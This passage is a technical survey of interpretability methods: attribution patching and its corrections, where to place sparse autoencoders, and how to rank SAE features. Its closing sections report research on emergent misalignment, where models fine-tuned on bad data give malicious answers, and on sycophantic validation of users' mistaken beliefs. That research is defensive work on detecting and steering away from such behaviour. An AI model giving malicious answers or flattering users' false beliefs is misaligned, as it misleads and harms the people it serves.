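AtP* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct effect on m and its indirect effect through later layers, which may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.6, for a total of 0.4. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 8 per cent, the estimated total drops to 0.03 and the component falls far down the ranking. To break up such cancellations, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. Two of the worst false negatives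 this fixed had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects.

The repeated backward passes are worth the extra compute mainly for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation depends on the particular prompt, so averaging over many pairs reduces it, and for neurons on a whole dataset Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching. To check for components that AtP* missed, they patch random subsets of everything outside the shortlist and calculate how large an overlooked effect could be. They tested the methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. However, they judged them by how little compute they needed to find the most important components, so the results don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

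### When attention shifts to a duplicate

Even activation patching can make an important component look unimportant. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing only the first position's attention score shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score has no effect either. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

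Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show that it also makes the gradient vanish. If sₖ is the attention weight of position k and gₖ is the derivative of m with respect to that weight, the gradient for the attention score of position j is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

When all positions with a substantial weight contribute the same thing, every difference that matters is zero.

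Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), changes only the backward pass. It computes the softmax gradient from flatter weights. If flattening gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first score in the example becomes 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08 instead of roughly zero. GIM also treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, which removes from the gradient the self-repair that comes from rescaling the residual stream.

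GIM's remaining modification is to halve the gradient through products. Suppose a query is 4X and a key is 5X, with X = 3. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting X to zero removes all of it. The gradient times the change in X gives 360, because it counts the full 180 once for the query and again for the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. Halving is exact here only because the counterfactual is zero. In the earlier example of a², where a moves from 1 to 3, it would lower the estimate from 4 to 2, although the true effect is 8.

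AtP* scores are meant to predict the effect of patching one component alone, while GIM scores are meant to credit components that matter only jointly. A researcher who tests GIM's top heads one at a time should therefore expect some of them to have no effect.

### Holding nonlinear operations fixed

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, also replace the ordinary gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) borrows its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants:

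| Operation | What the backward pass holds constant | Models that used the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The number it divides by | All |
| GELU or SiLU activation | The ratio of output to input | All |
| Linear map | Nothing | All |
| Attention | The attention weights | None |
| Product of two activations (a gate) | Half of the product, which halves the gradient | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |

For activation functions, RelP replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. GELU, for example, is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At an input of −0.75 it is at the bottom of the dip, with an output of −0.17 and a slope of almost exactly 0. The ratio there is about 0.23, which is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. If patching moves the input to 0, RelP correctly estimates a change of 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, while the gradient gives about 0. For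 other counterfactuals, the ratio gives only an approximation. RelP still fails for ReLU(a − 1) at a = 0, because the output there is 0 and so the ratio is too.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP scores with the effects measured by activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Attribution patching and RelP each take two forward passes and one backward pass.

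Few of the other gains were that large. For the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, RelP did slightly worse than attribution patching (0.962 against 0.979). In Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, it raised the correlation from 0.471 to 0.622 for MLP outputs and from 0.230 to 0.549 for the residual stream, which still leaves much of the variation in effects unexplained. A few very wrong scores can also greatly lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is particularly poor for the first MLP, which works like an extension of the token embedding. RelP seems a clear improvement for whole MLP layers in small models, but there is little evidence for larger ones.

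RelP can also replace integrated gradients when the components are SAE features. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits chosen with RelP were about as faithful as those chosen with ten-point integrated gradients.

### The error comes from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang start from the error itself. Write δ for the change a′ − a. By Taylor's theorem,

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

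H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of m with respect to the activation. The first term extends ½ m″(a)(a′ − a)², which corrected the estimate in the a² example, from one number to many. If the second derivatives change smoothly along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper limit on how fast they change. Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points on each path, and the resulting bound held for 82 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

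Dividing the second-order term by the estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

When a moves from 1 to 3 in the function a², R = 8 / (2 × 4) = 1, which correctly indicates an error as large as the estimate. When R is small, the straight-line estimate is probably good enough.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature cannot be estimated reliably from the component's own activation function. The second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's own, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. They conclude that AtP* and GIM, which they class as local fixes, are bound to be incomplete. The fixes do seem incomplete, but they helped in a small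 test on the heads of Pythia-410M, where AtP* reduced the error from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent and GIM reduced it to 2.6 per cent. The second-order correction reduced it to 1.0 per cent.

The correction requires only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, and not the full matrix H, which would be impractical to compute for a long activation vector. One backward pass computes the gradient and keeps a record of the computation. The program then takes the dot product of the gradient with δ, and a second backward pass differentiates this number to give Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ gives the correction.

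For large patches, the remainder dominates and one step can overshoot. The multi-step version splits the path into K equal parts and applies the correction separately in each, which divides the bound on the remainder by K².

Zhang and Wang describe how to get the correction for all heads from one joint product. This has the same side effect as moving everything at once in EAP-IG. In the example m = ab, the joint product assigns ½ to a and ½ to b, although patching either one alone does nothing. Correcting the estimates of isolated effects requires a separate product for each component, or an argument that the interactions are small.

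### How much the correction helps

The main test covers attention heads on three tasks: IOI, completing a fact, and "greater-than", where the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
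|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
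| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

The correction works well on IOI, except that a single step overshoots badly in Pythia-410M. It barely helps on facts, and integrated gradients does no better there, even though it should converge on the exact effect with enough points. On IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.3 to 18.5 per cent. Curvature probably doesn't explain all the remaining errors, and some may come from how the experiment patches or measures the heads.

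Zhang and Wang compared scores from GIM and attribution patching with the effect of patching one head at a time. GIM was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks in this comparison, and its error on IOI in GPT-2 was 54.7 per cent. However, GIM is not designed to estimate the effect of patching one head at a time.

The error depends on the type of component at least as much as on the model. Typical errors of plain attribution patching were 4 to 7 per cent for heads, about 35 per cent for neurons patched before their nonlinearity, 4 to 6 per cent for neurons patched after it, and over 40 per cent for the whole residual stream. The estimates were best for SAE features. For about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2, on IOI, they had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects before any correction. Patching a single feature changes the residual stream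 only slightly, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small change. This result covers one model and one task, but it suggests that the plain gradient is a reasonable way to choose which features to examine.

### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang recommend a three-step procedure:

1. Screen all components with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose reliability score R exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3.
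3. Fix the flagged estimates with the second-order correction.

For example, one attention head in layer 4 of GPT-2 has a true effect on IOI of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The procedure flags the head because its R is 1.32, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

As a detector, R is sensitive but not very precise. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only the estimates flagged at a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97 per cent of the full correction's gain with a reported 28 per cent of its compute. That saving is questionable because R contains the same δᵀHδ term as the correction, so anyone who has computed R for every component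 can apply the one-step correction with no extra compute. Flagging saves work only if the fix needs more compute than that, as the multi-step correction and activation patching do.

The procedure also fails on the ReLU example. At a = 0 the slope and the second derivative are both zero, so the estimate is 0 and the correction adds 0. The theory requires a second derivative all along the path, but the ReLU has none at a = 1, where it bends. R is 0 divided by 0. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero, so the component would be flagged, but the one-step fix would leave its estimate at 0. The multi-step version does better because it recomputes the slope further along the path. With five steps, starting at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, three of the slopes are 1 and the estimate is 1.8.

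Smooth functions with long flat stretches cause nearly the same problem. In the saturated softmax above, adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall in attention weight from 0.003 to only 0.02, when the true fall is 0.88. AtP* gets the correct value by recomputing the softmax. When a gradient has to pass through an SAE encoder, the ReLU and the TopK rule add true kinks and jumps. Zhang and Wang leave open how large a problem this is.

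A safeguard that needs less compute is to measure a few components' effects exactly, by patching them, and use the errors to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that most errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components and adds the median error to every estimate that they did not check. It uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest scores. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this cut the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using all the measurements on the largest scores.

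Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from calibration prompts, which cut the error in the heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on new prompts. The approach doesn't require knowing what causes the errors, so it could in principle help with kinks as well as curvature, if the sampled components are typical of the rest.

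### Learning a ranking

All of these corrections still compute a score from gradients of the original model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores instead. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Turn each score sᵢ into a mask between 0 and 1 by computing σ(sᵢ + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and c is whatever constant makes the masks add up to k.
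3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture of its normal value and its counterfactual value. A mask of 0.7 means 70 per cent normal.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

With scores of 2, 0 and −1 and a budget of 1, the masks are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. A budget of 2 raises all three without changing their order. Because the budget varies from step to step, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits. They produce a ranking in which, like the nested dolls the method is named after, each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

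The gradient methods are the first step of this training. Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient with respect to the scores equals, up to a constant shift, the gradient times the change in activation, computed in the partly masked model. One step of plain gradient descent, averaged over budgets, gives a form of integrated gradients. Further steps let a component's score respond to which other components the mask has removed, so the scores can reflect that at least one of the two attention positions that hold the same value has to stay.

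The learned rankings produced better circuits than gradient methods on the benchmark Arora and colleagues used, though integrated gradients sometimes matched or beat them on very small circuits. That gap closed when small budgets were sampled more often. The methods differed mainly on MLP layers, and much less on attention heads.

Training takes many passes, while attribution patching takes three. For neurons and SAE features, Arora and colleagues used 5,000 steps per task. Training also produces only a ranking. A score of 2 does not mean that the logit difference changes by 2, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so anyone who wants to know how much a particular feature contributes still has to patch it.

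## How do researchers decide where to train a sparse autoencoder?

An SAE learns its features from activations at one site in a model, so a researcher has to pick the site before there are any features to score. The researcher chooses the layer, the kind of activation (residual stream, MLP output or attention output) and the token positions to examine. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which gives 36 combinations of layer and kind, not counting positions or separate heads.

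### What each site contains

The residual stream after layer 7 combines the outputs of all layers up to that point, so an SAE trained there can show that some information is available, but not which layer supplied it. An MLP output contains only what one layer's MLP adds, and an attention output contains only what one layer's heads gather from the token positions they attend to.

Information can also bypass a site. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) patched both attention layers of small models and transferred only part of the distinction under study. Patching the skip connection, which carries the residual stream past the attention layers, recovered the rest, 0.47 of the distinction. An SAE trained only on attention outputs would miss the part carried by the skip connection.

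Sometimes the right place to train an SAE is on one component of an attention head. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studies how models pick the item in a list that meets a condition, and looks for the condition in the heads' query vectors. An SAE trained on the same heads' outputs might find features for the chosen item but none for the condition.

Token position matters because a component can have a role at one token and none at another. In the IOI circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name act at the second "John", while the name movers act at the last word.

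### Localise, then decompose

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Score the candidate sites by activation patching or attribution patching, using the metric for the behaviour.
2. Train an SAE at each high-scoring site, or load one that somebody else has trained.
3. Replace the site's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model and check that the metric survives.

Without the third step, a researcher may spend weeks reading features from which the relevant information is missing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, whose study of the IOI circuit follows below, use two scores for it. Sufficiency is the metric with the reconstruction in place divided by the metric of the untouched model. For necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the dataset mean plus the reconstruction error. If the error carries nothing useful, this should do as much damage as mean ablation:

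necessity = 1 − |m(mean + error) − m(mean)| / |m(original) − m(mean)|

Suppose the metric is 3.3 originally, 3.0 with the reconstruction, 1.3 under mean ablation and 1.8 with the mean plus the error. Sufficiency is 3.0/3.3 = 0.91, and necessity is 1 − (1.8 − 1.3)/(3.3 − 1.3) = 0.75, so the error carries some of the information. Unlike faithfulness, sufficiency doesn't subtract a baseline, so an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1.3/3.3 = 0.39.

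### SAEs at the sites of a known circuit

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the already known IOI circuit to choose where to train SAEs. They trained them on the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, at the token positions where each head performs its function in the circuit. They trained some SAEs only on IOI sentences and others on ordinary web text.

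They compared both kinds with supervised features, which they computed from labels. Each sentence has three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which of the two comes first. The supervised feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then roughly

a ≈ mean + u(indirect object) + u(subject) + u(order)

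Changing Mary to Mike means subtracting Mary's feature from the activation and adding Mike's. If Mary's feature is (0.6, 0.2) and Mike's is (−0.3, 0.5), the edit adds (−0.9, 0.3) to the activation.

There were three tests:

- **Approximation:** the sufficiency and necessity scores above.
- **Control:** an algorithm removes a few SAE features and adds a few from the counterfactual sentence, to bring the activation close to its counterfactual value. The score is how often the model then predicts the same token as it does after ordinary activation patching. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, since an edit that swaps nearly everything doesn't separate one attribute from another.
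- **Interpretability:** how well the sentences that activate a feature match an attribute, such as "the subject is John". The F1 score used here is high only if the feature fires on most of the matching sentences and on few others.

Supervised edits agreed with activation patching more than 80 per cent of the time. The SAEs trained on IOI sentences approximated the activations less well, though not drastically. They could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits with the web-text SAEs often required changing 32 or more features, which could replace almost the whole reconstruction. The web-text SAEs gave no better control than IOI-trained SAEs whose feature directions were frozen at random values. Yet the IOI and web-text SAEs both had many features with clear descriptions, so readable features at the right site were not enough for control.

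Part of the problem was poor training. In a follow-up, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) searched more carefully for good SAEs at about 50 sites. They also tried gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Swapping a single gated SAE feature for another worked almost as well as the supervised edits. TopK SAEs mostly did better still, even with k fixed at 3, which allows one active feature for each attribute. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe both variants as competitive with supervised features.

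These improved SAEs were all trained on IOI sentences. The SAEs trained on web text, which are closer to the ready-made SAEs most researchers use, remained weak. So for a narrow question, it may be worth the effort to train a small SAE on activations from the task.

Even a good SAE at the right site can miss a variable. The queries of one name mover in layer 10 carry the names of both the indirect object and the subject, and ablating either changes the metric by about 0.5. The SAEs learned many features for indirect objects there but few for subjects. The supervised features for indirect objects were slightly longer vectors than those for subjects, and when Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the indirect-object features from the activations, the SAEs learned more subject features. An SAE reduces its loss most by reconstructing whatever takes up most of the activation, which may not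 be what affects the output most.

### Tracing a feature to heads and tokens

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their SAEs at a point where the outputs of different attention heads are still separate. An attention layer multiplies its heads' outputs by one more matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The SAEs take their input from just before that matrix, with the outputs of all heads concatenated into a single vector. Each feature's direction therefore has a separate block of numbers for every head. They used one SAE for the whole layer because several heads may produce a feature together.

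The blocks give a simple estimate of which heads write a feature. Head k's share is the length of its block divided by the total length of all the blocks. In a layer with two heads, blocks of length 0.96 and 0.28 give shares of 77 and 23 per cent. These shares depend only on the decoder's weights, so they are the same for every input.

Direct feature attribution measures the contributions on a particular input. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constants, a feature's activation is

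w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + …

where zⱼ is the output of head j and wⱼ is the matching block of the encoder's weights. Each term is one head's contribution. A head's output is itself a sum of value vectors weighted by attention, so its term splits further by token. Say a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors have dot products of 1.6 and 0.6 with w₁. The tokens contribute 1.44 and 0.06, for a total of 1.5.

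With attention weights and normalisation held fixed, the value vector at the most important token is a linear function of the residual stream, which is a sum of earlier outputs. The recursive form splits those outputs into features of earlier attention SAEs and repeats the process for each feature. It stops at MLPs, because their nonlinearity prevents this linear decomposition, and it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

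Researchers can also use gradients to find which attention heads, across layers, contribute to a feature. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses the activation's projection onto a feature's direction as the metric and runs attribution patching backwards from there. For features that respond to spatial relations, the high-scoring heads clustered near the feature's own layer.

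Kissane and colleagues used the decoder shares to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, reading the ten features most strongly tied to each. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single role. One head in layer 10 had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses. On both tasks, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in that layer. A high attribution score for a head therefore does not show which of its roles produced it.

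### What the position signal turned out to be

Kissane and colleagues then studied the IOI circuit's position signal, which Wang and colleagues had thought might encode the distance between the two mentions of "John".

Kissane and colleagues used the known circuit to choose the site. They looked at the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads, at the second "John". After checking that the reconstructions preserved the behaviour, they set each layer 5 feature to zero in turn, and three features stood out. All three fire on repeated names, but they differ in whether the first mention came before or after "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store", "John" comes after "and".

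They tested this idea without the SAEs. One set of counterfactual prompts had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Patching in the two layers' outputs from these prompts preserved 93 per cent of the metric, measured against zero ablation. Patching in outputs from prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43 per cent.

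This is strong evidence against the distance hypothesis, since the added text changed the distance but had little effect. It is weaker evidence that "and" alone determines the signal. Something else must account for the 43 per cent, and "alongside" may partly play the same role. The hypothesis came from SAEs but was tested with ordinary patching, so the result doesn't depend on the feature descriptions being right.

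### Finding the heads from their codes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) train the SAE first and then use it to find the heads, which reverses the usual order. They need positive examples, which require the circuit, and negative examples, which look similar but have no right answer. For IOI, a positive example is "Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", and its negative version replaces the second "Elon" with "Andrej".

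They average each head's output over the token positions and train one small SAE on just ten examples, half of them positive. For each head and example, they keep only the index of the most active feature, which they call a code. A head's score is the number of distinct codes that appear only on positive examples, divided by the number of distinct codes that appear on any example. If a head produces codes 3, 17 and 42 on positive examples and codes 3 and 8 on negative ones, its score is 2/4 = 0.5. Heads that score above a threshold go into the circuit.

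The process takes under 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and requires no patching. O'Neill and Bui compared the selected heads with hand-made circuits for three tasks: IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. Their method matched these circuits better than ACDC and two other methods did, except that ACDC was better at matching the connections in the docstring circuit. It also found the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which other automated methods tend to miss. With all other heads ablated, the 40 heads it chose for IOI gave a metric of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model and 4.11 for the 26 heads of the hand-made circuit.

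The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because O'Neill and Bui chose the threshold that best matched the hand-made circuit. A new behaviour has no such circuit to guide the choice, although the best thresholds for IOI and greater-than were similar. The codes also show only that a head's output differs between the two sets of examples. A head whose output reflects the change to "Andrej" would score well even if no later component used that output. The method doesn't require researchers to choose a metric, but its results depend heavily on which negative examples they choose. It seems most useful for quickly shortlisting heads for patching.

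### Putting the effect into the training

Attribution can also influence which features an SAE learns. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that reconstruction errors of the same size can have effects on the model's loss that differ by a factor of up to 1,000, depending on their direction. Ordinary training treats errors of the same size alike.

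Their gradient SAE changes the TopK rule to keep the k features with the largest values of

zᵢ × (1 + β |vᵢ · ∇L|)

where zᵢ is the feature's coefficient, vᵢ is its direction, L is the language model's loss and β sets how much the gradient counts. They used β = 100,000 because the slopes are tiny. Take two features with coefficients 2.0 and 0.5 and slopes of 0.00001 and 0.00009. Their scores are 2.0 × 2 = 4 and 0.5 × 10 = 5, so with k = 1 the weaker but more influential feature wins. The SAE still uses the coefficient 0.5 in its reconstruction, and the training objective is still the reconstruction error.

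In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with k = 32, 34 per cent of the gradient SAE's features were inactive over five consecutive batches, compared with 43 per cent for a TopK SAE. Replacing the model's activations with its reconstructions also harmed predictions slightly less. The largest gain was in steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations. On average, steering with gradient SAE features raised the probability of the tokens they point towards more than five times as much as steering with TopK features, and raised the probability of other tokens less. The strongest features of both SAEs had about equal effects, but the gradient SAE had fewer features with no effect. Human raters found the features of both SAEs equally readable.

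The method uses the gradient of the loss on general text. On most tokens, this gradient gives no extra weight to a feature that matters only for subject-verb agreement, so researchers still need to choose a site for the particular behaviour they are studying. The method also shares the weakness of first-order estimates, because where the loss is locally flat, the gradient term vanishes and the rule goes back to ranking by size. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) goes further in image networks by training SAEs on attribution scores instead of activations.

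### When the important site gets a low score

A site's score applies only to the metric used to compute it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained a model on two copying tasks and used denoising to locate each. The model copied the first item mainly through the keys of the second attention layer and the last item mainly through the MLP. Someone who had measured only the first task would have put the SAE on the attention layer and learned little about how the model usually does the second. Either part could still support both tasks, however.

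The right site also varies from one trained model to another. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, the first attention layer carried most of the distinction in 31 models, and the second did so in 14.

An error in the scores does more harm here than at later stages. Attribution patching ranked the important layer 4 head only 27th on IOI, so a researcher who trained SAEs for just the top 20 heads would miss it, and no later analysis of features would reveal the omission. The gradient may also be least accurate at this step, since Zhang and Wang found it far less accurate for the whole residual stream than for single SAE features.

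Whole sites are few enough to patch directly. Patching GPT-2 small's 36 sites at every position takes 27 minutes with the same prompts and hardware as in the earlier estimates. It therefore makes sense to choose sites by activation patching and use the gradient only for the features inside them. Patching one site at a time can still miss redundant ones. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* first patches heads individually, then learns a sparse mask that selects a set of heads jointly.

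Researchers can also load SAEs for every layer. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B, using 26 ready-made SAEs with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in total. Attribution patching took 10 GPU-hours, while steering groups of features to test their influence took about 240. Loading every layer's SAE removes the risk of skipping a layer, but all 26 were trained on MLP outputs, so they don't directly show what the attention heads move between tokens.

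## Which of the thousands of features at one place cause the behaviour?

Even at a well-chosen site, an SAE may have hundreds of features active on a single token, and most of them have nothing to do with the behaviour. Researchers rank features by how much their activation differs between two conditions, by how steeply the output changes along each feature's direction, or by the product of the two, which is attribution.

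### Three rankings of the same features

Let L be the model's loss on some completion, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes it. A lower loss means a more likely completion. Take three features on one prompt:

| Feature | Activation minus its average | Slope of L along the feature's direction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.40 |
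| C | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

Attribution here is minus the product of the two middle columns. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature went back to its average. The estimated rise is 0.04 for A, which would make the completion about 4 per cent less likely, and 0.40 for B, which would make it 33 per cent less likely.

A ranks first by activation, B by attribution, and C by gradient alone. C's activation is at its average, so C contributed nothing unusual to this completion. It may still be the best choice for pushing the model towards the completion, since adding a little of it would have the largest effect.

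Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested how much the gradient adds to the activation. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the output. (Despite its name, it involves no new training, unlike the gradient SAE of Olmo and colleagues.) They took questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, set the top-ranked features at layer 9 to zero and counted the answers that stayed exactly right:

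| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

At layer 31, removing the longest list of features left 69.5 per cent of answers correct when the features were ranked by activation and 6.5 per cent when they were ranked by GradSAE. With an SAE for Llama 3 8B, removing the features ranked by GradSAE also lowered accuracy more, but the gap was smaller.

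On average, the 51-feature lists ranked by activation and by GradSAE shared only 18 per cent of their features. When Shu and colleagues asked different questions about the same passage, the activation lists overlapped by 90 per cent from one question to another, and the GradSAE lists by 50 per cent. These prompts share almost all their text, so they activate almost the same features, but the questions have different answers.

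A wrong answer can mean only that the intervention damaged the model. In a harder test, Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top ten features with those from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer 8.0 per cent of the time with GradSAE and 4.6 per cent with the activation ranking. GradSAE is good at finding features that an answer depends on, but those features rarely carry enough information to make the model give the other question's answer.

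### What an activation shortlist can miss

Activation rankings remain a common first step because they need no gradients. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), for example, ranks features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones. It keeps the top 300, then amplifies each and discards those that barely change the model's output probabilities. This second step cannot recover an influential feature that ranked below the top 300. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the top features by activation statistics was suboptimal for steering across several methods and tasks.

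*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a larger version of this procedure to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect car advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after such training. They ranked 2.1 million SAE features by how much their average activation had risen, steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, a "toxic persona" feature, ranked only tenth by activation increase. It was still among the 1,000 tested, but another important feature might rank too low to be included.

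The procedure also requires two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without it, but researchers often have only the first.

### Attribution on paired completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the activation ranking with one that needs a single model. They sampled several completions of the same prompt and picked pairs in which one completion showed the behaviour and the other did not. For each token of the prompt and each feature, they computed

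δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation vector at a middle layer, ā is its average over many other prompts, d is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. This is attribution patching with mean ablation as the intervention, applied to SAEs that typically have 2 million features.

They then took the score for the completion with the behaviour, subtracted the score for the one without it, and averaged over tokens and pairs. This removes features that help with both. Suppose a feature's projection is 0.5 above average and its slopes are −0.8 for the misaligned completion and −0.7 for the aligned one. The scores are 0.40 and 0.35, so its final score is only 0.05. The feature probably helps the model write any answer to this prompt.

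The prompt comes before the completion, so its activations are the same for both completions and only the gradient differs. The final score is therefore ordinary attribution for the metric log P(misaligned) − log P(aligned), which extends the logit difference from single tokens to whole completions.

As a simplification, the formula uses the projection of the whole activation onto d instead of the coefficient that the SAE's encoder computes. Feature directions overlap, so a feature whose coefficient is zero can still get a high score when a similar feature is active.

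Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to two behaviours. They studied broad misalignment in a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions. They also studied undesirable validation, where a model endorses a user's beliefs when it should not, using 148 pairs. For each behaviour, they took the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by the difference in activation between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one.

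The researchers used steering as a separate test of both lists. They suppressed each feature in the misbehaving model, amplified it in the well-behaved one, sampled new completions and had GPT-5 grade them. For both behaviours and in both directions, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

One feature ranked first on the attribution lists for both behaviours. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, the largest effects of any feature on either list. The words its direction points towards include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it makes the model aggressive and inflammatory. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. The political texts alone would give little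 reason to connect it with flattering a user's mistaken beliefs.

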